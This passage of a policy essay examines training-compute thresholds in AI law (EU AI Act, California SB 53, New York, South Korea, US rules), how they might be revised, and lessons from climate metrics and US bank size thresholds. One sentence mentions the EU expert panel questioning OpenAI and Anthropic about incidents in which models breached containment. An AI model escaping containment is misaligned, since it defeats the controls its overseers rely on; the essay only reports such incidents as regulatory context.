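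There is no public sign that the Commission has placed any model in the group because of its capabilities alone. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which announced that enforcement would begin on 2 August, mentions no designations. Its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, mentions none either. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. A complete list that gave the grounds for each entry would show whether any model was included for its capabilities alone, but neither announcement refers to one.

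The power to designate exists for models like DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model trained with less than half the threshold's compute. A regulator that never uses this power is in practice regulating by compute alone.

One reason for the lack of designations may be that the expert panel is new. The Commission appointed its 60 members only in June 2026, ten months after the duties for general-purpose models began, so nobody could send a qualified alert before then. In November the panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. Its most concrete contribution so far has been to suggest questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models breached containment.

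The AI Office now has better ways to learn about smaller models. Employees of AI companies can report violations through a secure whistleblower tool, and businesses that build on someone else's model can complain about its provider through another channel. Neither tool is designed to measure capability, but a company that finds a supposedly ordinary model doing something alarming can report a suspected breach, and the Commission could then designate the model.

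### California's yearly recommendations

California's law covers a developer as soon as it starts to train a model above the 10^26 threshold. Heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with $50 million in sales would therefore not have the heavier duties unless it were a subsidiary of a very large technology company.

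The thresholds are in the statute, so only the Legislature can change them. The Department of Technology, the state's IT agency, must advise it every year on "whether and how" to update the definitions. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the definition of a frontier model should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, and that of a large developer to well-resourced ones. This is a clearer aim than the EU's instruction to reflect the state of the art. If the frontier moves far above 10^26, the department has a direct reason to recommend a higher threshold.

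The department also has to weigh several practical matters:

- whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will apply to it
- how simple it is to work out who is covered
- whether outsiders can verify the answer
- what thresholds other governments and international standards use
- what academics, companies, the open-source community and public bodies think

The first three criteria closely resemble Heim and Koessler's case for training compute. A capability test does badly on the first and often on the others. The statute does not forbid the department from recommending a different measure, but its criteria favour a new compute threshold. The department must also align with any federal definition as far as the law's purposes allow.

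As far as public records show, the California Department of Technology has not yet published its first recommendations. It accepted comments until 1 June 2026 and has until 1 January 2027 to submit them. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of agency reports, showed none filed in August. The register lists due dates up to 2039.

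An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have allowed faster changes by letting the Attorney General issue regulations adjusting which developers it covered. Legislators removed this power in September 2025 and replaced it with the yearly report, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). This was one of many changes meant to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold starting in 2027.

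The present arrangement makes changing the threshold slow. If the department recommends a new number on 1 January 2027 and the Legislature passes it that year, the change would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. By then, at the growth rate used in the earlier example, the largest training run would be 4.5 times as large as when the department made its recommendation. An Attorney General could probably have acted sooner, though companies would have had a single official to lobby or sue.

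One argument for leaving the decision to elected legislators is that moving the threshold changes who has to obey the law. California requires a yearly report on whether to change the threshold, which the EU does not, but whoever writes the report cannot make the change, and the Legislature can ignore it indefinitely.

### New York, South Korea and Congress

Other governments have mostly copied the 10^26 threshold. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 added a cost test, covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing to train. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distillation cost more than $5 million. This provision was meant to catch distilled models that an ordinary compute count can miss. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to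 California's law, with a revenue test of $500 million.

South Korea's government can change its compute threshold by presidential decree, without returning to the National Assembly, much as the Commission can change the EU's without a new EU law. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on developers whose systems exceed the threshold. The decree sets it at 10^26 operations of training compute and adds further conditions about how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people.

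Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the US Congress in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a federal testing programme. If it passed, it could matter in California even without overriding state law, because the state's Department of Technology would have to take the federal definition into account.

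Because many governments use the same figure, developers can do one calculation for several laws. This agreement is weaker evidence that the figure is right than independent choices would be, since the later rules largely took it from Executive Order 14110.

### Two American rules that did not last

The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers had to report, and to update the definition as needed. Its own numbers, including 10^26, applied only until the Secretary did so. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule that kept 10^26, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The 10^26 threshold therefore stayed in force until the revocation, and legislators later wrote it into laws that are much harder to amend.

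The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Commerce Department issued in the last days of the Biden administration, had a threshold that could rise without the department changing the rule. It restricted exports of the weights, or learned parameters, of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. If a company had published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a less powerful closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer have been controlled.

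This rule makes sense for export controls, because stopping a foreign buyer from obtaining a model achieves little when a better one is free to download. It would be a strange rule for safety law, because publishing a dangerous model does not make an equally dangerous closed one safe, and a single company could loosen the rules for all its competitors by releasing its weights. Nobody found out how well the mechanism worked, because in May 2025, just before most of the framework's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework.

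## Which way, how often and by what rule should a threshold be revised?

A regulator should raise its compute threshold as training runs grow if it wants to examine only the most advanced models, but lower it as training methods improve if it wants to catch every model with a given capability. No single threshold can do both, and the two aims lead to very different numbers within a year or two. For the first aim, a review every six months is enough, provided the law specifies what happens if the reviewers cannot agree.

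### Raising and lowering

Suppose the largest training run takes 10^27 operations and the threshold is 10^26. As in the earlier five-year example, assume that each year the largest run grows 4.5-fold and training methods become three times as efficient. After one year, the threshold would have to rise to 4.5 × 10^26 to stay at a tenth of the largest run, but fall to 3.3 × 10^25 to keep covering models as capable as those that took 10^26 operations a year earlier.

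In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) intends the 10^26 threshold to rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems and governments can concentrate on the five to ten companies that can afford them. Belfield assumes that more compute will keep producing better models and accepts that big improvements in algorithms would weaken the case.

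Heim and Koessler find support for a rising threshold in the EU's AI Act. The Act compares models with the most advanced ones without giving a date, so they think the comparison group changes over time. They also argue that regulators can learn what smaller models will later be able to do by studying the most advanced ones. This knowledge is useful only if regulators can act on it once the smaller models arrive.

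Proposals for low thresholds mostly come from people who want to ban large training runs, a much stronger measure than examining the results. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) are both full draft treaties. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for halting large runs and gives 10^25 as an example of an initial ceiling. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) has a much higher limit, as does *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and others, 2025), a plan included in the comparison in *How to Catch a GPU*.

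| Proposal | Ban above | Licensing, registration or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 | 10^21 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 (example) | Not specified |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 |

In a 2023 treaty, Miotti states that dangerous systems will need less compute over time and expects governments to lower the treaty's limits. Two years later, *A Narrow Path* set a limit a thousand times higher. Even people who have the same fears can disagree about where to set the limit, or change their minds.

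A ban needs a wider safety margin than a filter. If a filter misses a dangerous model, the regulator may still deal with it later, but supporters of these treaties fear a system that nobody could stop once it existed. Scher and colleagues therefore set their limit at 10^24 operations, below the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, although 50 to 100 existing models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not post-train them with more than 10^23 operations. The paper's precedents include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made navies scrap ships they had already built.

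A shortage of reviewers is no reason to raise the threshold for a ban, since a model that is never trained needs no review. The practical limit on how low the threshold can be set is detection. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that inspectors could find most undeclared facilities with 10,000 H100 chips unless they were deliberately hidden, but that smaller sites are much harder to spot. A site with 1,000 H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation could perform 10^24 operations in about a month.

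The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require every cluster of more than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. But if training methods improved 3-fold a year for three years, the same chips could reach the same capability in about ten weeks. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, which would slow this fall in training time.

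### Why a threshold might fall slowly, or rise

Heim and Koessler treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a regulator should lower its compute threshold, because a given capability may become less dangerous as society adapts. For example, companies might use AI to fix security flaws before criminals exploit them.

Suppose methods improve 3-fold a year, and better defences let society cope each year with models equivalent to twice as much compute. The threshold then needs to fall only 1.5-fold a year. If defences let society cope with four times as much compute each year, the threshold could rise by a third annually. Nobody has measured how fast society adapts, and society could become more vulnerable. If attackers gained more from AI than defenders, the threshold would have to fall faster than methods improved. The rate at which methods improve is therefore an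 "upper limit" on how fast the threshold must fall only if a given capability becomes no more dangerous over time.

Better knowledge can also justify a higher threshold. Regulators now cover many models because those models might be dangerous. If tests repeatedly show that models of a certain size are safe, regulators have less reason to keep examining them. Limited staff is another reason to raise the threshold.

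Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the threshold, but a lower threshold would place the duties on start-ups and universities, which have the least money to meet them.

Cheaper chips are a weaker reason to change a threshold. The AI Act lists increased hardware efficiency as a possible reason to amend its threshold. But cheaper chips only let more developers train a model with 10^25 operations, without making that model any more or less capable. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that a regulator might raise the threshold to keep its workload manageable, but warn that society would then be accepting more risk.

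### The framework of Erben and colleagues

Erben and colleagues wrote the most detailed plan for updating the EU threshold. They would raise it from 10^25 to 10^26 and then adjust it to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The enforcement authority would review the threshold twice a year with help from technical experts, considering how many models it covers, how much more capable recent models have become, and how quickly methods are improving.

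Each review would set a threshold for the months ahead. If the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.5-fold a year, it roughly doubles in six months, so the reviewers would allow for a doubling over that period. They would also publish a non-binding range for later periods to help developers plan training runs.

The authority would also raise the threshold if evaluations of the models it examined kept finding very little risk. Evidence of serious risk would have to come from tests and from monitoring after release.

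Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because doing so also brings in old models. They would first use other powers to regulate capable smaller models, which in the EU would mean designating those models individually. In the data that Kumar and Manning used, 19 models had exceeded 10^24 operations by the end of 2023, but only four had exceeded 10^25. Lowering the EU threshold to 10^24 today would therefore add 15 models from 2023 or earlier, unless the law also included a cut-off date.

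The recommended threshold of 10^26 does not fit the recommended target of 10 to 20 models very well. In September 2025, Epoch AI had estimates above 10^26 for three models and above 10^25 for 23. A threshold that covered 10 to 20 models would have been between 10^25 and 10^26. Raising it straight to 10^26 would have left the authority with very few known models to examine.

The report's summary recommends reviews twice a year, while its detailed chapter leans towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. According to the chapter, a permanent team builds up knowledge and can respond quickly to a breakthrough, whereas a committee that meets occasionally may miss a trend. The two approaches can work together if the team monitors developments all year but normally changes the threshold only on set dates. The chapter itself suggests adding emergency procedures and minimum intervals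 between changes.

A more serious weakness is that the framework assumes leading models will keep using the most training compute. Erben and colleagues warn that thresholds would stop working if developers kept the same base models and improved them with post-training that used little compute, but they saw no sign of this in 2025. OpenAI's reported reuse of one base model for several generations of reasoning models makes the warning look more relevant now, although post-training no longer uses so little compute. Ansari points out that the framework also leaves out inference. If a model became dangerous only when run with far more inference compute, the reviewers would have no inference threshold to adjust.

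### Five rules compared

A legislator can keep the threshold fixed or update it in one of four ways. Each of the five options gives companies a different opportunity to influence the result.

| Rule | How it works | How a company could exploit it | What the regulator must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | The number stays the same until someone changes the law | Stop training just below it | Each model's training compute |
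| Scheduled review | Officials reset the number on set dates | Time releases and disclosures around the reviews | Also the number of models, their test results and the cost of reviews |
| Frontier-relative threshold | The number is a set fraction of the largest run | Announce or conceal a very large run | The true size of the largest run |
| Continuous expert assessment | A permanent body changes the number when the evidence warrants it | Give the experts selective evidence | The same as for a scheduled review, but all the time |
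| Effective compute | The number stays the same, but each model's compute is multiplied by an efficiency factor | Hide better methods or do badly on tests | Test results, training methods and a reference model |

A fixed threshold is the easiest for developers to plan around. Scheduled reviews are nearly as predictable if the authority publishes its projections and gives notice. Under continuous assessment, a developer could start a training run below the threshold and finish above it because the experts lowered the threshold during the run.

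A frontier-relative threshold follows a simple formula, but its value depends on what competitors do. Kumar and Manning describe a version that would be fixed for each quarter. At the start of the quarter, the regulator would identify the largest model so far and apply the rules to any new model within a factor of ten of it. They forecast about 15 such models a year, which would suit a regulator with a fixed number of staff, but their 90 per cent range is 6 to 35.

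A threshold set at one-tenth of the compute of the largest training run would have been 5 × 10^25 FLOP in September 2026, when Grok 4 still held the record, putting it between the EU and Californian thresholds. It would have stayed there for more than a year, even as better methods reduced the compute needed for the same results.

A large company could also raise this kind of threshold to its own advantage. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and the company's two largest models used 10^27 and 3 × 10^26. If the company then reports a run of 5 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26, and the smaller of the two models falls below it, along with many of its competitors' models. The company might not even have to do the run, because regulators mostly rely on the figures that companies report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the three jurisdictions it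 examines has an independent technical way to check those figures.

Erben and colleagues suggest following the trend across several frontier models instead of the single largest run, so that one announcement has less effect. Brundage and colleagues instead define frontier AI by time, as AI no more than 12 months behind the state of the art, so a huge but mediocre training run would not change who was covered. But someone would have to judge how far behind each model was, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that time-based limits have problems too.

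### The same three years under each rule

The differences are easiest to see with one set of assumptions. These starting values are invented for illustration:

- The largest run takes 10^27 operations and grows 4.5-fold a year.
- Methods improve 3-fold a year.
- All five thresholds start at 10^26.
- The scheduled review resets the threshold every six months to a tenth of the largest run so far, and the figures below are from just before a review.
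- The experts give equal weight to following the frontier and following a fixed capability, so they choose the midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

| Rule | After one year | After three years | Largest run after three years, as a multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 910 |
| Scheduled review | 2.1 × 10^26 | 4.3 × 10^27 | 21 |
| Frontier-relative threshold | 4.5 × 10^26 | 9.1 × 10^27 | 10 |
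| Continuous expert assessment | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 500 |
| Effective compute (converted to ordinary operations) | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25,000 |

After three years, the highest threshold is about 2,500 times the lowest. The fixed threshold, the experts' threshold and effective compute would cover a new model trained with 10^27 operations, but the other two rules would exempt it. Only effective compute would cover a new model trained with 10^25 operations, even though it would be more capable than a model trained with 10^26 at the start of the three years.

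The experts' threshold hardly moves, because growing budgets are a reason to raise it and better methods are a similarly strong reason to lower it. A panel told to balance everything could work for three years and set almost the same threshold as a legislature that never revised it. That threshold would neither keep up with the largest run, which uses 500 times as much compute, nor catch the capability that the experts originally wanted to catch, which now takes only a fiftieth as much.

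The scheduled review does well here because every review leads to a decision. If officials agreed at the first two reviews and then deadlocked, the threshold would still be 4.5 × 10^26 after three years, and the largest run would be 200 times as big. They would have done only slightly better than a legislature with a fixed threshold.

The effective-compute threshold would end at 3 × 10^25 ordinary operations if methods improved 1.5-fold a year instead of 3-fold, and at 8 × 10^23 if they improved 5-fold. The fixed, scheduled and frontier-relative thresholds would not change, because none of them depends on an estimate of algorithmic progress.

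### Why effective compute is attractive and hard to use

Effective compute changes the metric instead of the threshold, by multiplying a model's training compute by the gain in efficiency since a base year. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 effective operations and methods have become 27 times as efficient. A new model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations then counts as 1.35 × 10^26 and is covered, while a model trained with the same number of operations in the base year still counts as 5 × 10^24 and stays exempt. Erben and colleagues are reluctant to lower the threshold because that would also cover older models. Effective compute avoids this problem because each model keeps the efficiency factor from when it was trained.

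Heim and Koessler's ratings suggest that a threshold in effective compute would need updating less often than one in ordinary compute, but the regulator would have to keep revising the efficiency factor instead.

Multiplying the compute of all models trained in the same year by one factor, such as 27, would also leave their ranking unchanged. To account for one company training more efficiently than another, the regulator needs a separate factor for each model, which is much harder to estimate.

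The first difficulty is choosing what to measure, since loss is a poor measure of danger and test scores can jump suddenly. Post-training complicates the choice further, because it can greatly raise a model's efficiency factor within a month of the end of pre-training.

The choice of reference model matters just as much. Based on estimates by Gundlach and colleagues, a 2023 training run of 10^24 operations would count as 3.4 × 10^27 if the reference were an LSTM but only 10^25 if it were an early transformer.

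Estimates of the yearly gain from better methods are very uncertain, even with modern models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* first estimates how much extra compute helps within one family of models, then works out how much of the remaining progress came from better methods. Using Meta's original Llama models, it finds a 5-fold gain a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 2 to 10. With Llama 2 it finds a 4-fold gain, with an interval of 1 to 10, so the data cannot rule out no progress at all. A company would have good reason to sue over a threshold revised using the top of these ranges, because a yearly gain of 10 compounds to a factor of 1,000 over three years, compared with a factor of 8 for a yearly gain of 2.

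Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could fund ablation studies, in which researchers remove one improvement at a time and measure how much performance drops. Small studies are affordable, but Gundlach and colleagues warn that an important improvement may look modest in small models. Studies at the scale of frontier models would show the improvement's real value, but Erben and colleagues call the cost prohibitive.

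Another obstacle is that a developer can measure effective compute only once it has a model to test. Publishing the figures could also reveal how good a company's methods are, which might intensify competition.

For these reasons, Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation for now. They think it suits companies, because a company can run the same tests on all its own models and knows fully how each was trained. A company might, for example, run new safety tests whenever effective compute has risen 4-fold. They think that with agreed tests and more research, effective compute could become the "GDP per capita" of AI, a rough but standard measure that everyone knows how to calculate.

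Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a simpler way to use the same information. The regulator would keep counting ordinary operations but would lower the threshold when a model reached a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than the previous best. If that level used to take 10^25 operations and a new model reached it with 2.5 × 10^24, the regulator could cut the threshold to a quarter of its previous value. The regulator would need only one estimate, rather than one for every model. But a single efficient company could set the limit for everyone, including developers who do not know its methods. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also add a large safety margin because current tests are imprecise.

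### Making reviews lead to action

Experts disagree about how often to review a threshold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) recommends a review at least once a year, because outdated thresholds can be too loose or too strict. It also recommends checking whether the regulator can still detect violations and whether the rules are achieving their purpose. Erben and colleagues suggest a review twice a year, and Heim and Koessler suggest one every couple of months.

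At 4.5-fold annual growth, the compute used in the largest training run increases by about 30 per cent in two months, 110 per cent in six months and 350 per cent in a year. The European Commission accepts compute estimates that are off by as much as 30 per cent, so a change to the threshold every two months would be about the size of the permitted error. Reviewing the evidence every two months is still sensible, because a breakthrough could come between scheduled revisions. Six months is a reasonable interval for changing the number, while a year is long enough for the largest run to more than quadruple.

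Setting a review date does not guarantee a decision, as the Kyoto Protocol's postponed assessment of the climate metric showed. California's technology department has a deadline but cannot change the threshold, and the European Commission, which can change its threshold, has no deadline. A better clause would give one body the power to change the threshold, a deadline for deciding whether to, and a stated aim, such as covering the 15 largest recent models.

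The clause should also specify what happens if that body does nothing. Under most laws, the old number stays in force, so anyone who prefers it can keep it by delaying. A law could instead move the threshold automatically to a tenth of the largest verified run unless officials choose another figure by the deadline. People who wanted a lower threshold would then have a reason to help officials decide. A limit on each automatic change would keep one very large run from raising the threshold too far. If one company's run raised the record from 10^27 to 7 × 10^27, a threefold limit would move the threshold from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 instead of 7 × 10^26.

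Under the emergency procedure in Scher and colleagues' treaty, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. By default, the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would start with only the United States and China as members, and either could refuse, so a change that one of them disliked would be hard to keep. For a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe, a stricter default would let an emergency reduction stand until both governments agreed to reverse it.

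Lawmakers can also specify what evidence triggers an early review. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a threshold for AI speeding up a company's own progress that could serve as a model. It is crossed if the company's frontier models gain capability at least five times as fast as an earlier baseline, measured over at least three months. Without the minimum period, two good models released a week apart would look like an enormous acceleration. A compute law could use a similar test to require a review within 30 days, leaving officials to decide what to do about the compute threshold.

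Reviewers also need evidence about models below the threshold. If they test only models above it, they may find those models safe and raise the threshold, but they will never find a reason to lower it. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, partly to learn how quickly methods are improving. A regulator without the power to monitor such runs could test a few of the best smaller models before each review, including some that anyone can download.

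## Where does the comparison with climate metrics fail?

The comparison fails in three main ways. Risks from different AI models do not add up the way warming does, there is no agreed limit on risk from which to derive the right weights, and developers can change how much capability they get from each operation. These failures weaken the case for relying on one compute measure. They weaken the case for periodic revision less, and the speed of change in AI makes that case stronger.

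US banking law, which sorts banks by size, is a closer parallel in several respects, and researchers have studied what happened when Congress raised a threshold fivefold.

### Two models do not share an atmosphere

A tonne of methane from a cattle ranch in Brazil warms the planet as much as a tonne from one in Texas, because both mix into the same air. Governments can therefore add them up. A GWP is calculated for one extra kilogram in today's atmosphere, so adding works best for amounts too small to change the atmosphere much. A single country's yearly emissions are generally small enough.

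The risks from different AI models can't simply be added together, as the warming from different greenhouse gases roughly can. Suppose two models each have a 1 per cent chance of helping someone cause a particular disaster. If the chances are independent, the combined risk is about 2 per cent. If both models would help the same attacker in the same way, the combined risk stays near 1 per cent, because the second model adds no new help. If the attacker can use each model for the steps that the other refuses, the combined risk could be well above 2 per cent. The models' total training compute is the same in all three cases.

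This is a strong objection to using compute for national totals or a cap, which is how climate negotiators use CO2-equivalent. It hardly affects the thresholds in force, because they apply to one model at a time. The laws that set these thresholds do add up the operations used to train a model, which is a problem because some kinds of training are much more productive than others. Neither point affects whether the thresholds should be revised.

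### No agreed limit on risk

Economists can calculate the cost of a poor climate metric by working back from a temperature limit. Tanaka and colleagues also assume a globally connected emission market, or a worldwide emission tax, so that every polluter faces the same relative prices. AI law has neither a limit on total risk nor any trading in compute. Without them, there are no shadow prices from which to calculate how many pre-training operations one reasoning operation should count for.

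The lack of a limit weakens the case both for using a single metric and for revising it. A climate panel could report that GWP100 had begun to add 4 per cent to the cost of meeting a target, whereas an AI panel that thought equal weighting looked wrong could not calculate the cost of the error or determine which weights would be best.

Moving a threshold is easier to justify, because a regulator needs only a practical aim, such as covering the 15 largest recent models. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that clearly stating the desired outcome can guide the choice of threshold. They call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and want lawmakers to be able to replace the metric as well as update its values.

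Defenders of compute can reply that climate policy also started without a target. Governments chose GWP100 for Kyoto more than a decade before they agreed on a temperature limit. Tanaka and colleagues wrote in 2021, after governments had adopted GWP100 again for the Paris Agreement, that the cost of keeping it permanently was still unclear. The metric also depends on a value judgement, and its figure for methane is uncertain. If such defects disqualified a metric, countries would have had no common one for the past three decades.

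GWP100 is imperfect but turned out to be close to least cost, which is a good reply to anyone who rejects compute merely because it is imperfect. But that result was partly accidental, and researchers discovered it only because they had a temperature target to test GWP100 against. Nobody can yet run the same test on compute, so its defenders have no particular reason to expect a similar result.

### Engineers keep changing the conversion

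Once people choose the time horizon of a GWP, the atmosphere determines methane's factor. The factor is the same for every emitter, and scientists anywhere can check it. A farmer can emit less methane by keeping fewer cows or changing their feed, but cannot change how much heat each tonne of methane traps.

AI engineers, by contrast, are paid to get more capability out of each operation. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their advice on the EU threshold would probably have been different a year earlier, because the field had changed so quickly. They found that only DeepSeek, among the companies that had released reasoning models, had shared details of its training methods or how it had divided its compute. Much of their guidance therefore relies on limited data and informal conversations with AI companies' employees.

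The IPCC can revise a GWP from published research, but an AI regulator would need the trade secrets of the companies it regulates to make a comparable revision. A factor that differs between companies and changes with each new method is a poor basis for a lasting metric. This variation is also a reason to revise the metric more often, though each revision will be less well informed than the IPCC's.

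### Faster drift and fewer vetoes

Methane's official GWP100 rose by a third in 17 years, or about 9 per cent over the five years between stocktakes. If training methods improve 3-fold a year, the compute needed for a given capability changes by that much in four weeks. Even at 1.5-fold a year, the same change takes 11 weeks.

The cost-effective rate for methane changes faster than the official one, and is perhaps a fairer comparison. But even on the overshoot pathways it takes decades to triple, so governments would have some warning. There is no similar way to predict the next reasoning method or architecture in AI.

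Because the link between training compute and capability changes quickly, lawmakers need to review the measure more often, but they would have to abandon it only if the link disappeared altogether. They cannot copy the stocktake's five-year schedule, because in the earlier example the largest training run grew about 1,800-fold in that time.

Regular revision is also more practical for AI regulators because they need fewer people's consent. The consensus rule that has helped to keep GWP100 in place applies only in the climate talks.

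AI regulators have less need for a common measure than countries comparing their climate pledges do. The EU and California could use different measures without making either law meaningless, although developers would have more calculations to do.

### When developers respond to the measure

Attaching a duty to a number gives people a reason to change the number. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that a statistical relationship tends to break down once governments use it for control.

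Polluters also respond to climate metrics, as governments intend. A gas company can lower its CO2-equivalent total by plugging a leak, which helps the climate, but it has few honest ways to report less methane while releasing the same amount. An AI developer, however, has several ways to reduce the training compute legally counted for a model without making the model much less capable, such as distilling it from a larger one.

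A developer near the threshold could also stop training early. With the scaling exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for small transformers, cutting a run from 1.2 × 10^25 operations to 10^25 would raise the reducible part of the loss by only 1.7 per cent. A bank that made the same proportional cut in its size would give up a sixth of its assets.

Stopping training early to stay within the EU threshold would weaken the leading developers' models more than models just above the threshold. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations, the size of Grok 4's, would have to be 50 times smaller, and its reducible loss would rise by 44 per cent. Stopping early is therefore mainly an option for developers just above the threshold, and the leaders would need another method, such as distillation.

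Nobody outside the companies can tell how often training runs stop just short of a regulatory threshold, because estimates of undisclosed training compute are far too imprecise to show a 10 per cent gap.

Developers may find ways around the counting rules, which is another reason to use more than one measure and to revise the rules when they do. But each revision gives companies another chance to lobby.

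### The bank threshold

Large US banks must publish detailed accounts, so economists can see much more clearly how they respond to a threshold. After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to apply stricter rules to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The rules covered capital, easily sold assets, plans for an orderly closure, and stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* explains that the rules were aimed at banks whose failure could destabilise the financial system.

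Total assets are a proxy for that danger, much as training compute is for AI. The threshold counts every dollar equally, although a dollar lent to a struggling property developer is riskier than a dollar in government bonds. Congress did not limit the banking system's total risk, and banks do not trade their assets under a cap. A fixed threshold also covers more banks as prices rise and the economy grows.

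In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for stricter bank rules to $250 billion. According to NYU's *"Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act" is Enacted*, the increase took effect in two stages, and the law passed by 258 votes to 159 in the House and 67 to 31 in the Senate. The law exempted banks between $50 billion and $100 billion from the stricter rules, but the Federal Reserve could still apply them to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 regulators replaced the single threshold with three, at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion.

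### Banks just below the line

If banks avoid a threshold, unusually many should be just below it and unusually few just above. Hou and Warusawitharana (2018), in *Effects of fixed nominal thresholds for enhanced supervision*, counted the banks within 20 per cent of two Dodd–Frank thresholds, before the crisis and after the act. The last column shows the average of the quarterly ratios.

| Threshold | Period | Banks just below (average) | Banks just above (average) | Ratio |
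|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 2003–2006 | 10.5 | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| $10 billion | 2015–2017 | 22.6 | 8.1 | 3.3 |
| $50 billion | 2003–2006 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| $50 billion | 2015–2017 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

The researchers repeated the count at $25 billion, where no major rule began, and found a ratio of 1.4 in both periods. That makes it more likely that the rules caused the bunching. The evidence is much stronger at $10 billion than at $50 billion, where the later figure depends on about five banks.

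Bunching affects lending. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below a threshold increased their assets and loans more slowly. Hou and Warusawitharana add that a bank may wait below a threshold and then cross it in one jump by buying another bank. An AI developer might similarly train a series of models just below 10^25 and then one far above it, since a model slightly over the threshold would bring all the duties for little extra capability.

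When the thresholds changed in 2019, the bunching moved with them. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) compares bank sizes before and after the change. Before the change, about three-quarters of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion. Afterwards, bunching below $50 billion eased, and banks grew past that size about twice as often. New bunching appeared below $100 billion and, less clearly, below $250 billion.

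The new thresholds did not stop banks from growing. Four banks crossed $100 billion in assets in the years before the change, and five in the years after. These numbers are too small to prove much, and inflation and pandemic savings were increasing banks' assets at the time.

Economists can also use bunching to estimate what a rule costs, because a bank will limit its growth to avoid the rule only if that costs less than complying. The Cleveland Fed cites a 2023 study by Alvero, Ando and Xiao, which used this method to estimate that a bank just above $50 billion paid about $4 million a year to comply with Dodd–Frank. Only about $1 million of that came from the rules that began at $50 billion. Banks say that crossing the current $100 billion threshold can cost tens of millions of dollars a year. The two figures refer to different rules, but a regulator would be wise to check companies' cost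 estimates against their behavior. The European Commission could eventually try this method for AI, because providers of general-purpose models below 10^25 also have to document their training compute.

Hou and Warusawitharana discuss several ways to improve fixed thresholds: periodic reviews, automatic adjustment for inflation, scores that combine several indicators, and requirements that increase gradually with size. Gradual requirements would suit AI well. If required testing rose steadily with training compute, a developer would gain very little by stopping just short of any particular amount. The 2019 bank rules made requirements partly gradual by replacing one large step with several smaller ones.

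### What happened after Congress raised it

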